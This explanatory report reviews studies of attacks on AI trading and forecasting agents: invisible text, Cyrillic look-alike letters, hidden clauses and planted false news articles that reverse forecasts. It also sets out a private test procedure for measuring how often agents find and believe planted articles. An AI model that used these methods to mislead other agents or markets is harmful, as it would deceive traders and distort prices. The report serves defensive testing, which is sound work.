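A 2.87% success rate is low for one attack, but if 20 different attacks reached an agent and each had an independent chance of working at that rate, the chance that at least one worked would be about 44%. Copies of one attack would tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the figure. Training agents on more attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research that Zorz (2026) reports on in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*. A larger collection may just contain the same attack many times.

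### Text that people cannot see

A hidden instruction can be visible on the page. It can also be invisible to people but readable by a program that extracts the page's text, for example if its letters have zero size or match the background color. The NCSC, in an example The Record repeats, describes a job applicant who hides a command in a CV so that screening software approves it.

An attacker can hide a false claim in the same way, so invisible text can be part of either kind of attack. A hidden claim is easier to defend against than an ordinary false report because the operator doesn't need to know whether it is true. Publishers have little reason to hide news in a headline, so the operator can compare the text the program extracted with the text a browser displays and hold back anything that appears only in the extracted version.

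*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured how much such changes could cost a trading system. The system traded ten large US stocks in a 14-month simulation from February 2024 to April 2025. It combined a price forecast with a score for how positive each day's headlines were. FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, produced the score. The system returned 19.2% with genuine headlines.

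They then altered the headlines about one stock on one day, left everything else unchanged, and ran the simulation again. They repeated this for each stock and each day with news, using two methods:

- **Altered characters.** They replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. The system failed to match 99.1% of the altered headlines to the right stock, so it lost that news.
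- **Hidden clauses.** They added an invisible phrase with bad news about the company. This reversed the score of 65.6% of headlines, from positive to negative or the other way round.

The hidden clause was false evidence. It commanded nothing, so a defense that looks only for commands could have let it through.

On average, the altered characters reduced the 14-month return by 3.7 percentage points and the hidden clauses by 3.2. Both did the most damage when they changed Tesla's headlines for a single day, February 28, 2024, which lowered the return by 17.7 points. Rizvani and colleagues describe this drop as a loss of annual return, but the simulation measured total return over 14 months. The best result for the victim came from altering Nvidia's headlines on February 29, which raised the return by 4.6 points.

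These losses seem too large to be the value of the missing news. A version of the system that read no news returned 7.9%, so 14 months of headlines about ten stocks added 11.3 points. Losing one day's headlines about one stock lowered the return by a third of that gain on average, and by more than the whole gain in the worst case. More likely, one changed trade altered how much money the system had for every later trade, and the differences built up. The study shows that invisible changes can alter trades, but its figures are not a reliable estimate of what an operator should expect to lose.

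The effect also depended on the model. When characters were altered, the share of headlines that GPT-5 matched to the right stock fell from 94.5% to 50%, while the share for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, fell only from 96.7% to 88.4%. Hidden clauses reversed 40% of o3's scores and at least 80% of the scores from five of the ten models.

A simple program that changes Cyrillic look-alikes back to Latin letters stopped the character attack every time, in under a tenth of a second per headline. Attackers can use other look-alikes, such as a vertical bar for a lowercase L. Genuine headlines also contain vertical bars, so a program can't safely replace them all. Operators should also check the software they use to scrape text from web pages. Of four popular scraping libraries that Rizvani and colleagues examined, only newspaper3k removed hidden text, and none corrected look-alike characters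 by default.

They also invited 83 people who work in financial technology to take a survey, and 27 replied, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds. Fifteen called it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could lead an AI system into a wrong trade, and nine called it very realistic. The question covered manipulated news of any kind, so the answers don't show that practitioners expect invisible text in particular. People who worry about the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

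### Commands and false reports in the same test

Wang and Saxena compared the two attacks directly in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Their main agent ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. It received one day's prices and technical indicators for a stock, along with the agent's current position and some news. It then decided whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. It made each decision in a single step and had no tools, so it couldn't look anything up.

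First they recorded the agent's decision for each of 15 US stocks with genuine news. Then they added one planted item and asked again, ten times for each pairing of item and stock. They counted the attack as a success if the action or the number of shares changed. Running the agent 150 times without a planted item produced no changes, so its decisions rarely, if ever, changed by chance.

False information changed 62% of decisions, while commands changed 14%. Among the types of false information, concrete events worked best, at 79%, and vague claims about the mood around a stock worked least well, at 51%. Two of the invented events changed the decision for all 15 stocks in all ten runs.

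Two kinds of attack complicate the comparison between false information and commands. One of the five kinds of false information presented a few chosen indicators and told the agent to decide on those alone, which is partly a command. Excluding it would make the average for false information 64%. One of the four kinds of command tried to misuse tools the agent didn't have, and excluding it raises the average for commands to 16%. The gap between the averages remains large in either case.

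Commands can still be harmful. On two stocks, Amazon and Nebius, they changed more than half of the decisions. Wang and Saxena also wrote their commands in advance and did not adapt them to the agent, whereas Dziemian and colleagues' contestants could adapt theirs.

A small follow-up varied the wording of the false reports. One report, about a chief executive's arrest, had worked in every run, but it never worked once the researchers removed either its named source or its urgent wording, even though the claim was the same. Hedged wording cut success by 60% to 80%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility rather than to verifiable evidence.

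That conclusion needs more support, because they tested each report on a single stock with five runs per wording. They also cite an earlier study in which the claimed publisher made no difference to systems that forecast probabilities. Either way, an operator can't filter on these cues, because genuine breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent.

In most of the tests, the planted item came after the genuine news, under a label that marked it as adversarial. A real attacker would not add such a label. For four models, Wang and Saxena repeated part of the test with the item written as an ordinary headline at the top of the news, using 12 of their strongest false reports on three stocks.

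| Model | Decisions changed, labelled item | Decisions changed, blended item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Testing only with labelled items would have suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. The item's position changed along with its label, so either could explain the difference. Wang and Saxena ran this comparison only with false reports. If labels also helped the models reject commands, the 14% figure is too low, and the size of the gap between blended commands and blended reports is unknown.

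GPT-4o, the larger version of the main model, rejected every fake panel of technical indicators and every fake claim that several sources agreed, all of which contradicted the genuine indicators in its context. But it changed its decision in 93% of runs that included a concrete false event, which nothing in its context contradicted.

GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its decision in 45% of runs overall, about the same as GPT-4o's 44%. It ignored the false events for the two stocks in which it had no position, but often acted on them for the three in which it did. Unlike GPT-4o, it was also misled by the fake indicators in 60% of runs. The tests covered five stocks and five planted items, all labelled, with three runs each. They did not include later models such as GPT-6 Sol, so the results don't show how today's strongest models would do.

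The 62% success rate counts any change, including one in the wrong direction, so it is not the chance that a false report makes money for an attacker. In a separate test with more realistic events, 87% of the changes went the way the report implied. The measure can also miss an effect. When the agent already owned a stock, no attack succeeded, but only because the agent was going to sell anyway.

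The test also has a more basic problem. A good trader should react to news of a chief executive's arrest, so an agent that responded perfectly to genuine reports but had no way to check them would also score close to 100%. To tell gullibility from ordinary usefulness, an operator would have to give the agent matching true reports and measure how often a defense makes it ignore them. Wang and Saxena similarly recommend comparing defenses at the same rate of wrongly blocked genuine news.

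The setting also differs from a prediction market, where a forecasting agent may run many searches before giving a probability. This agent made one decision a day about a stock and never searched for confirmation, so forecasting agents need different tests.

### Small changes to genuine news

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used subtler false evidence. The researchers changed details in genuine Bitcoin news, such as a figure, a cause or the tone. They added the altered versions to an agent's news archive every day for 60 days of past trading in March and April 2023. An automated system wrote the changes and learned from which earlier ones had affected the agent.

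The planted items changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%). This version of the attack also altered the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident or afraid of losses, which someone who can only publish news could not do. Without that step, the planted items changed 14 decisions (23.33%).

Liu and colleagues also report a "misinformation exposure rate" of 69%. This is the share of retrieved items that were planted, not the share of runs in which a planted item reached the model. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the agent's decisions stayed the same. In Wang and Saxena's test, one dramatic false report could change every decision, even when they added 240 headlines of general market commentary, none of which contradicted it. The studies suggest that what a planted item claims matters more than how much planted text there is, but the comparison is loose because the agents, the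 assets and the ways of adding news all differed.

An operator can learn almost nothing from the financial results, because with one asset and 60 days, a few lucky trades can outweigh everything else. The agent's return fell slightly under attack, from 23.50% to 22.27%. For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested three older methods of writing false news, which changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%. They also don't report how many decisions change between runs without an attack, so some of the 16 changes might have happened without any planted news.

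They tested one defense, which gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had happened after similar periods in the past. With it, the planted news changed 11 decisions instead of 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The approach is still reasonable, because it gives the agent something to compare with the news. On a prediction market, it would work best for contracts with long price histories and less well for one-off events such as a drug approval.

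### Why text alone cannot settle the question

Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can reliably separate false reports from true ones if it reads each item alone and has no other information. A true report that a marathon has been cancelled can use the same words as a false one, so a filter that reads only those words must block both or neither.

The argument can be made more exact. Let *c* be the share of false reports that a filter catches, and *w* the share of true reports that it wrongly blocks. Then

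*c* − *w* ≤ *d*,

where *d* measures how much the two groups of text differ. Statisticians call it the total variation distance. It is 0 if every wording is equally common among true and false reports, and 1 if no wording ever appears in both groups. If *d* is 0, a filter that catches 90% of false reports also blocks 90% of true ones. If *d* is 0.2 and the operator will accept losing 5% of true reports, the filter can catch at most 25% of false ones.

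The limit therefore depends on how similar true and false reports are. As evidence of similarity, Wang and Saxena note that the cues that made their false reports work also appear in genuine news. Those cues overlap, but *d* depends on everything in the text. Some false reports contain errors that reveal them as false, such as naming an official who left years ago or announcing a drug's approval before its trials could have finished. A filter built on a language model can catch these mistakes without consulting other sources, because the model learned many such facts in training.

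A careful attacker can avoid such mistakes and test a report on a detector before publishing it. Liu and colleagues discarded altered items that their own detector flagged, and still had enough left to attack every day for 60 days. Filters that read one item at a time should therefore work better against careless attackers than careful ones, and an operator can't assume that a filter's results on old false reports will hold for new ones.

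A filter can also beat chance and still not be worth using. Suppose that one in 1,000 breaking reports is false, and that a filter catches 90% of the false reports but wrongly blocks 5% of the true ones. It would block about 55 true reports for each false one it stops.

This argument does not apply in the same way to hidden instructions or invisible text. A command to an AI program is worded differently from ordinary news, and a page displays invisible text differently, so a filter has something to detect.

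To judge a well-written false report, an agent needs information from outside the report. It could use several kinds, each with a weakness:

- **Who published it.** A company's signed filing is harder to fake than a post that claims to quote one. But a signature proves only where a statement came from, and genuine early reports often have no signature.
- **Independent sources.** Another source helps only if it learned of the event by its own route. Wang and Saxena recommend this check but did not test it.
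- **The agent's own data.** GPT-4o used the genuine indicators to reject the fake ones. Prices are less reliable as a check on news, since other deceived agents may already have moved them.
- **Later information.** Organizers may deny a false cancellation within an hour, but an agent that has already sold the contract can't use the denial.

Wang and Saxena tested one multi-agent setup, in which one agent weighed three analysts' views before the trade. This cut successful attacks to 9% of runs.

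A prediction market contract names its settlement source, which gives an agent trading it one advantage over an agent that trades shares. If that source is a drug regulator's approvals page, the agent can check the page before acting on a report that a drug has been approved. If the page doesn't list the drug, the report may be false, or the regulator may not have updated the page yet. An agent that always waits for the page will avoid acting on most false reports of approval, but by the time the page confirms a true one, other traders will probably have pushed the price close to $1.

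## Testing a forecasting agent with planted articles

An operator can measure how an agent handles false evidence by adding invented articles to a private copy of the news and comparing the agent's forecasts with and without them. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 did this with agents that forecast prediction-market questions. Zhang and Stadie tested recent models from five companies and rebuilt versions of two leading forecasting systems. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used small open models and a far larger archive.

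Such a test should measure separately how often the agent finds a planted article and how it reacts after reading one. An agent with a weak search engine may look safe because it rarely finds the article, even if it treats everything it reads as true. It would become less safe as soon as the operator bought a better search service.

### Keeping the false articles private

Nobody should publish a false article on the live web to run this test. Agents other than the operator's could trade on it within minutes, people could believe it, and copies on other sites could stay up after the operator deleted the original. Zhang and Stadie ran no live test because it would have meant planting false financial news on the open web. Lu and Zhang likewise added their articles only to their own copy of the news.

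A live test would also be a worse experiment. Genuine news would keep arriving between the run without the planted article and the run with it, so the operator couldn't tell whether the article or the genuine news had changed the forecast.

The copy of the agent used for testing should have no access to an exchange account. It also needs its own store of notes, which the operator deletes afterward. Otherwise a note about an invented event could reach the agent that trades real money.

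### The test in order

1. **Freeze an archive.** The operator saves the genuine news from a period before a chosen date and lets the agent search nothing else. Zhang and Stadie built nine such archives, each covering two weeks in 2026 and holding roughly 2,900 to 4,500 passages. Later news has to stay out, because an article that reveals the outcome would help the agent resist a false report. Publication dates are a poor guide to what is later: those in Lu and Zhang's archive ran from 1995 to 2029, so they went by the time at which a crawler had collected each article. The model's own knowledge can also leak the outcome. Zhang and Stadie therefore asked each model about 20 events after the cutoff, and every model answered "unknown" each time.

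2. **Fix the questions, directions and scoring.** Before any run, the operator writes down which way each planted article will push and what will count as a change. This prevents anyone from keeping only the articles that worked. For most of their prediction-market questions, Zhang and Stadie pushed against the side that the market favored.

3. **Run the clean forecasts twice.** The share that changes with no planted article present is the noise floor. It has to come from the agent under test, because agents differ widely. Wang and Saxena's simple trader never changed its decision in 150 repeats, while 12% of forecasts switched sides in one of Lu and Zhang's systems.

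4. **Add a genuine article.** The operator takes an article from the same period that the agent hadn't retrieved and puts it where the planted one will go. This shows how much any new document moves the forecast.

5. **Force the planted article into the context.** The agent now reads the false report at the top of its evidence. The reversal rate is the share of forecasts that first opposed the article and then moved to its side. The article should carry no label marking it as a test, since such a label made one model look immune in Wang and Saxena's experiments.

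6. **Let the agent search for itself.** The operator puts the article in the archive and runs the agent normally. The logs then show exposure, the share of runs in which the article entered the context, and how many forecasts reversed.

A test should compare each version of the agent with its own clean forecasts. Wang and Saxena first scored a group of debating agents against a single agent's clean decisions and found that attacks changed 74.5% of decisions. When they scored the group against its own clean decisions, the figure was 83.5%.

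An operator also has to adapt the scoring to trading. Both forecasting studies count a reversal when the probability crosses 0.5, but an agent decides what to buy by comparing its forecast with the price. If the drug contract costs $0.40, a forecast that rises from 0.30 to 0.45 reverses the agent's order without crossing 0.5. If the contract costs $0.70, a forecast that rises from 0.45 to 0.55 crosses 0.5, but the agent still bets against approval. The test should therefore record both the forecast and the order the agent would have placed.

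Small tests measure the reversal rate imprecisely. With 50 opposing forecasts and a reversal rate of 74%, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and with 200 it is about 6. Repeating the same question many times helps less than adding questions, because the repeats share one article and one set of news.

Cost should rarely be an obstacle. Zhang and Stadie's stock experiments took about 113,000 runs of their forecasting systems and cost $1,150 in model fees, and the prediction-market questions cost about $600 more. The articles need careful checking because an invented event may turn out to have happened. Zhang and Stadie searched the web for each event and had a person read every article they used, but they still found four faulty articles afterward, three of which named someone who had left office.

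### How models react to an article they have read

Zhang and Stadie used 183 stock questions, such as what a company's return would be over the next five days, and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic data. The prediction-market questions came either directly from Polymarket and Kalshi or from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test that, according to Epoch AI, asks for probabilities of events whose outcomes are not yet known. For each question, a model that was not being tested wrote one news report of an invented event, without including any commands.

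When the report was forced into the context, the models reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had opposed it. The rate was 88% for politics, 83% for economics and 51% for sports. Forecasts that already agreed with the report nearly always stayed on the same side.

Reversal rates on the prediction-market questions varied little between models, from 73% to 77%. On stocks they ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On a separate set of stock questions from ForecastBench, planted articles reversed 72% of seven-day forecasts but 54% of thirty-day forecasts. A contract that settles next week may therefore be easier to attack than one that settles next month.

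The genuine-article control shows that part of this is a reaction to any new document. A genuine article doesn't push toward an attacker's side, so Zhang and Stadie compared the share of decisions that changed in any direction:

| Questions | Changed by a planted article | Changed by a genuine article |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 64% | 22% |
| Prediction markets | 52% | 17% |

They attribute the remaining two-thirds of the effect to the invented claim. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the models reacted to the claim because it was false. The planted articles reported decisive events written to fit the question, and most real news is less decisive. Only a second control, using equally decisive true reports, could show how much of the effect is due to gullibility.

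The 82% figure also applies only to screened articles. Before the test, Zhang and Stadie kept a stock article only if it moved a separate model's forecast in the intended direction. An attacker could screen articles the same way, so the figure is a reasonable guide to a prepared attack, but a careless false report would probably have less effect.

### How often agents find the article

The two rebuilt systems search far more widely than a basic forecaster, which searches once and reads five passages. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs. It works in four stages:

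- Ten agents research the question separately, and each chooses its next search in light of what it has found.
- The system averages their ten forecasts.
- A supervisor, which is another agent, looks for disagreements, runs further searches and makes its own forecast. This replaces the average only if the supervisor is highly confident.
- A formula moves the result away from 0.5, because language models tend to give overly cautious probabilities.

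The formula turns a forecast *p* into *p*^α / (*p*^α + (1 − *p*)^α), where α is about 1.73. It cannot move a forecast across 0.5, but it can enlarge a mistaken bet. If a planted article had raised the average for the drug contract to 0.60, the formula would raise it further to 0.67. At a price of $0.40, the quarter-Kelly rule from the first section would stake about $1,120 of a $10,000 account instead of $833.

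The Grok system, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is simpler. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI gave its model the question and let it search the web and posts on X and run Python code. The system made eight forecasts this way and averaged them. It tied for second on ForecastBench, behind a group of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). By July 2026, AI models had probably caught up with that group, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

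When Zhang and Stadie added one planted article to the archive for 60 stock questions, the basic forecaster retrieved it in 17% of runs. At least one of the AIA system's agents retrieved it in 88%, and at least one of the Grok system's eight runs did so in 90%. Many searches from different angles will find an article that one search misses. A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Planting four similar articles instead of one left the basic forecaster's exposure at 25%, but planting four that covered the same invented event from different angles raised it to 59%. An operator who tests with a single article may therefore underestimate exposure.

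Exposure also depends on how much genuine news competes with the planted article. On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, the basic forecaster retrieved the article in only 5% of runs, because many real price reports ranked above it. But when Zhang and Stadie forced the article into the context, it reversed 88% of the forecasts that opposed it. There were only 19 such questions, but they show that an agent can be easily misled by a planted article even when competing news usually keeps it from retrieving one.

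Turning off search would remove this exposure but make the forecasts much less accurate. Alur and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 64 live markets that soon closed, the AIA system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it.

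Reading more material protects an agent only if its model weighs the planted article against the rest. When Zhang and Stadie forced the article in, the AIA system with three of the models reversed 54% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it, compared with 80% for basic forecasters using the same models. With Grok 4.20, the figures were 96% and 97%, so the extra agents gave almost no protection. The AIA supervisor sometimes noted that the article was thinly sourced but rarely overrode the average.

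### Combining exposure and reversal

An operator can combine these measurements into one estimate:

end-to-end reversal = exposure × reversal when read + (1 − exposure) × noise floor.

The first term covers runs in which the agent reads the article, and the second covers runs in which it doesn't but the forecast changes anyway. For the basic forecaster on politics, exposure was 33%, the reversal rate when the agent read the article was 88%, and the noise floor was about 5%. The formula gives 0.33 × 0.88 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 0.32, and the observed rate was 0.31.

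The same calculation for sports gives 0.23 × 0.51 + 0.77 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16, which matches the observed rate after rounding. For economics it gives 0.28 × 0.83 + 0.72 × 0.05 ≈ 0.27, compared with an observed rate of 0.30. These matches suggest that forcing an article into the context is a fair way to test what happens when a basic forecaster retrieves it on its own.

The table applies the formula to all three systems, using a noise floor of 5% for prediction markets and 20% for stocks. Zhang and Stadie measured both noise floors for the basic forecaster, so the predictions for the other two systems are rougher.

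| System | Questions | Exposure | Reversal when forced | Predicted end to end | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic forecaster | Sports | 23% | 51% | 16% | 16% |
| | Politics | 33% | 88% | 32% | 31% |
| | Economics | 28% | 83% | 27% | 30% |
| | Stocks | 17% | 80% | 30% | 33% |
| AIA system | Sports | 88% | 31% | 28% | 22% |
| | Politics | 98% | 63% | 62% | 63% |
| | Economics | 89% | 62% | 56% | 46% |
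| | Stocks | 88% | 54% | 50% | 33% |
| Grok system | Sports | 85% | 33% | 29% | 26% |
| | Politics | 97% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| | Economics | 83% | 69% | 58% | 57% |
| | Stocks | 90% | 93% | 86% | 41% |

The predictions for stocks are far too high for the two larger systems, probably because Zhang and Stadie counted a run as exposed if any one agent found the article, but gave the article to every agent in the forced test. If only two of the Grok system's eight runs find the article, the average may barely move. The operator of a multi-agent system should therefore record how many agents found the article, not just whether any did.

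The formula also helps separate an attack's effect from noise. The increase caused by the article is exposure × (reversal when read − noise floor). For the basic forecaster on stocks, that is 0.17 × (0.80 − 0.20), or about 10 percentage points. The other 20 points of its predicted 30% would have appeared without any attack. Both systems had an observed end-to-end rate of 33% on stocks, so an operator who compared only those rates would have judged them equally vulnerable, but the article caused more of the AIA system's rate because that system found it much more often.

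### When two planted articles disagree

An attacker might want the agent to stop trading rather than trade in a certain direction. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 stock questions by forcing in two invented articles that supported opposite forecasts. A cautious forecaster would have moved toward zero, but the models moved away from it. The share of the basic forecasters' predicted returns that were too small to act on fell from 68% without planted articles to 31% with the two conflicting ones.

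The attacker did lose control of the forecast's direction. The forecast followed the main article in 86% of cases when that article was alone and in 44% when the opposing article came after it. The content of the articles usually mattered more than their order. Over all the questions, moving the main article from first to second place lowered the share of forecasts that followed it only from 44% to 35%. Order had a larger effect in one run about Texas Instruments, where the model predicted a return of +4.0% with the good news first and −6.5% with the bad news first.

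The models' written reasoning mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations that Zhang and Stadie examined expressed doubt about the direction. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will hold back when the news is contradictory, or that it will allow for a conflict in its forecast just because it describes one. The experiment covered only stock returns, and the result might differ on a prediction market, where a model can express doubt by answering close to 50%.

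### Small models and a larger archive

Lu and Zhang show that a planted article can also turn up in searches of a much larger collection of news. They used 500 resolved ForecastBench questions and 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl News, a public collection of news pages. Their forecasters ran on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, the system ran six searches, rated the results for relevance, summarized the best ones and took the median of five forecasts.

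Unlike Zhang and Stadie, they found that adding articles had a large effect:

| Planted articles per question | Opposing forecasts that switched sides |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

The systems' designs may explain the difference. Lu and Zhang wrote articles from eight editorial angles, and this forecaster could keep ten articles. Zhang and Stadie's extra copies were paraphrases of one story competing for five places, and the end-to-end reversal rate was 28% with one copy and 29% with eight.

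The percentages in the table are raw rates for articles pushing toward yes. Part of the effect came from adding relevant text of any kind, since five balanced articles on the same topics moved 30% of eligible forecasts from no to yes. That leaves 44 of the 74 percentage points attributable to the planted claims. Lu and Zhang didn't run a balanced control with a single article, so the net effect of one article is unknown.

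A more cautious forecaster was more accurate without planted articles, but five planted articles moved its forecasts further. Its instructions were to rely on how often similar events happen and to distrust reports with a single source, and it kept only the five most relevant articles. This stricter relevance rule removed more genuine articles than planted ones, because the planted articles were written for the question and so looked highly relevant. With five planted articles each pushing against its clean forecast, its Brier score rose from 0.184 to 0.372, worse than always answering 50%.

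These forecasters were weak even without planted articles. Only 15% of the questions resolved yes, so someone who gave every question a 15% chance would have scored 0.127, better than any of the clean systems, and market prices scored 0.074. The experiment is good evidence that planted news can reach a forecaster through a large archive, but the effect may differ in size for stronger models.

Lu and Zhang also tested whether the publisher mattered. They labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, from obscure sites or from outlets common in the archive. The average shifts in probability were 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214, respectively. They conclude that the forecaster ignores where news comes from.

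The model may never have seen the publisher's name. Lu and Zhang's printed prompts have a place for the article but no separate place for its publisher, and the system summarized each article before forecasting. The result shows that the label gave no protection in this system, but not how a model would treat a publisher's name that it could see.

The finding is therefore compatible with Wang and Saxena's result that a false report stopped working once they removed the source named in its text. Wang and Saxena changed whom the report cited, while Lu and Zhang changed who supposedly published it. Zhang and Stadie's prompt did show a source beside each passage, and it listed a fictional news agency for the planted articles. The models usually followed those articles anyway, but nobody compared the fictional name with a famous one.

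An operator can test how a particular agent responds to an article's publisher and to the source cited in its text. The operator can first check the logs to see whether the publisher's name reaches the model. If it doesn't, telling the model to prefer trusted publishers can't work. If it does, the operator can change the publisher while keeping the text fixed, then change the cited source while keeping the publisher fixed.

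### Why average accuracy hides the harm

When Zhang and Stadie forced in the planted articles, the share of forecasts with the right direction on their 183 stock questions rose from 48% to 52%, a change small enough to be chance. An operator watching for worse forecasts might therefore miss such an attack.

Splitting the questions by whether the article had pointed the right way gives a very different result:

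| Article's direction | Questions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after reading the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| Right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| All | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The planted articles pointed the right way about half the time by luck, so the gains and losses canceled out, and the agent became roughly as accurate as the attacker's articles. A monthly accuracy report would have looked normal, but someone trading on the agent's forecasts would unknowingly have been making the trades the attacker wanted.

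The cancellation depends on how often the attacker's direction is right. On prediction markets, an attacker who pushes against the favorite will usually be wrong, so average accuracy should fall, while pushing toward the favorite could improve it. In Lu and Zhang's results, one forecaster followed planted news in both directions. Five articles pushing toward yes worsened its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451, but five pushing toward no improved it to 0.217, because most of the questions resolved no.

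In a test, the operator knows which outcome each article favors and can split the results as in the table. The operator doesn't have that information in live trading, so a stable accuracy record can't rule out an attack. Zhang and Stadie recommend monitoring the retrieved passages instead, including which passage decided each forecast. This can also give warning of an attack before the contract settles and accuracy can be measured.

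### Market prices and the live web

A trading agent normally sees the contract's price, which might make it harder to mislead. Lu and Zhang's printed prompts include no market price. In one of their examples, the market gave a 1% chance that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by June 30, and planted articles raised the forecast from 15% to 85%. Someone who knew the price would have had reason to question why no one else was buying. Zhang and Stadie's stock prompt includes a summary of market data, but they do not say whether the models saw contract prices for the prediction-market questions.

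Models rely on prices when they have them. On ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues found that showing the price improved the AIA system's Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075. The gain can be much larger for systems that don't search well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's own test models with and without prices, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models scored 51.5 without prices and 68.1 with them. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

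None of these experiments compared forecasts made from a planted article alone with forecasts made from the article and the market price together. Seeing the price might keep the model from changing its forecast. The model might also conclude that the market hasn't yet reacted to the news, which is when a trader would want to buy. An operator whose live agent sees prices should include them in the test, then repeat the test without them to learn how much they help. One ForecastBench entrant, Cassi, already has a model review any forecast that differs greatly from the market price, according to Bastani and colleagues. Such a review might have caught the Bitcoin forecast, but it could also stop an agent from acting on genuine news.

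The exposure figures are less certain than the reversal rates. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA and Grok systems from public descriptions and replaced web search with their own small archives. Their version of Grok couldn't search X or run code. A commercial search service ranks far more pages by its own rules, so it might return the planted article less often.

A large archive alone may not offer much protection, though. Lu and Zhang's searches returned 84% of their planted articles from an archive thousands of times larger. They placed five articles per question and took 20 results from each search, which made the articles easier to find. An operator should therefore set the test agent to read as many results as the live agent does.

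Both studies also put the planted articles directly into the archive. On the web, a search service must find and index the page, and it may do so too late or not at all. An operator can allow for this by multiplying exposure by the chance that the page is indexed in time. If that chance were 50%, the AIA system's exposure on politics would fall from 98% to 49%, and the formula would predict that about 33% of opposing forecasts would reverse, rather than 62%. The operator can estimate the chance without publishing anything false by timing how long the agent's search service takes to return genuine new articles from the kinds of sites in its inventory.

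## Estimating the price move and whether an attack pays

A planted article can change an agent's forecast without changing the market price. The agent may have only a few hundred dollars to spend, or other traders may sell it all the contracts it wants at the current price. A rough estimate of the effect is

price move in cents = (misled money − opposing money) / market depth.

Misled money is what agents spend because they believed the article, and opposing money is what other traders spend betting against them. Market depth is the money needed to move the price by one cent. If agents spend $10,000, opponents spend $4,000 and the depth is $2,000, the price rises by 3 cents. The sooner someone exposes the article, the fewer agents buy and the less time the distorted price lasts.

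The amount of misled money depends on how many agents follow the contract, what share of them find and believe the article, and how large their orders are. An agent that would otherwise have bet against the article counts twice, because the opposing side also loses its money. Depth is easier to measure. If the exchange's order book shows $20,000 of contracts on offer between $0.40 and $0.50, the depth is about $2,000 per one-cent move. Traders often withdraw their offers when news breaks, so a figure measured when trading is quiet may be too high.

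No study of poisoned AI traders documents a live attack on a prediction market. Zhang and Stadie tested forecasts on frozen archives and Wang and Saxena replayed past stock prices, so neither experiment could move a real price. The altered war map and the suspected tampering with a Paris weather station affected settlement sources, and neither scheme depended on AI traders. A real attack might also go unnoticed, because a misled agent's order looks like any other order. The best evidence on prices therefore comes from hoaxes that deceived people and from experiments in which manipulators placed trades.

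### What hoaxes have done to prices

The crash that followed the false Associated Press tweet in 2013 reversed within minutes, after the agency said that hackers had taken over its account. Wang and Saxena don't use the crash to estimate how many AI traders could cause another one, because they know of no published count of the automated readers involved.

In September 2021, a false press release on GlobeNewswire, a paid wire, announced that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price jumped more than 20%, then fell back after Walmart denied the story. This hoax is closer to the attacks Zhang and Stadie studied, because search services index paid wires.

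In both cases, someone with authority could quickly say that the story was false. Accusations about a company's accounts take longer to disprove. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* describes a false 2018 report that Farmland Partners, a real estate company, had fabricated much of its earnings. The share price fell by more than 40% in one day, and the people behind the report had already bet on a fall. The university also describes a study of 125,475 articles from sites that publish investors' own writing. False articles became more common in the days before companies announced their earnings, and lost their influence once the real figures came out. Contracts on scheduled announcements, such as an inflation figure or a drug approval, may be at similarly high risk just before the announcement.

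In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) studied a larger set of cases, 171 false articles about 47 companies that were identified in an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Twenty authors had written the articles as part of paid promotion schemes. Compared with genuine articles on the same sites, the false ones raised trading volume by more than 50% over three days and made prices about 40% more volatile. The smallest companies' share prices rose by an average of 8% over six months, but lost the whole gain within a year and ended 2.5% below where they had started. Large companies' prices did not react.

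The 8% rise probably overstates the effect of the articles alone. Kogan and colleagues found that small companies tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings at the same time as the false articles, apparently as part of a coordinated campaign, so those announcements may have caused some of the rise.

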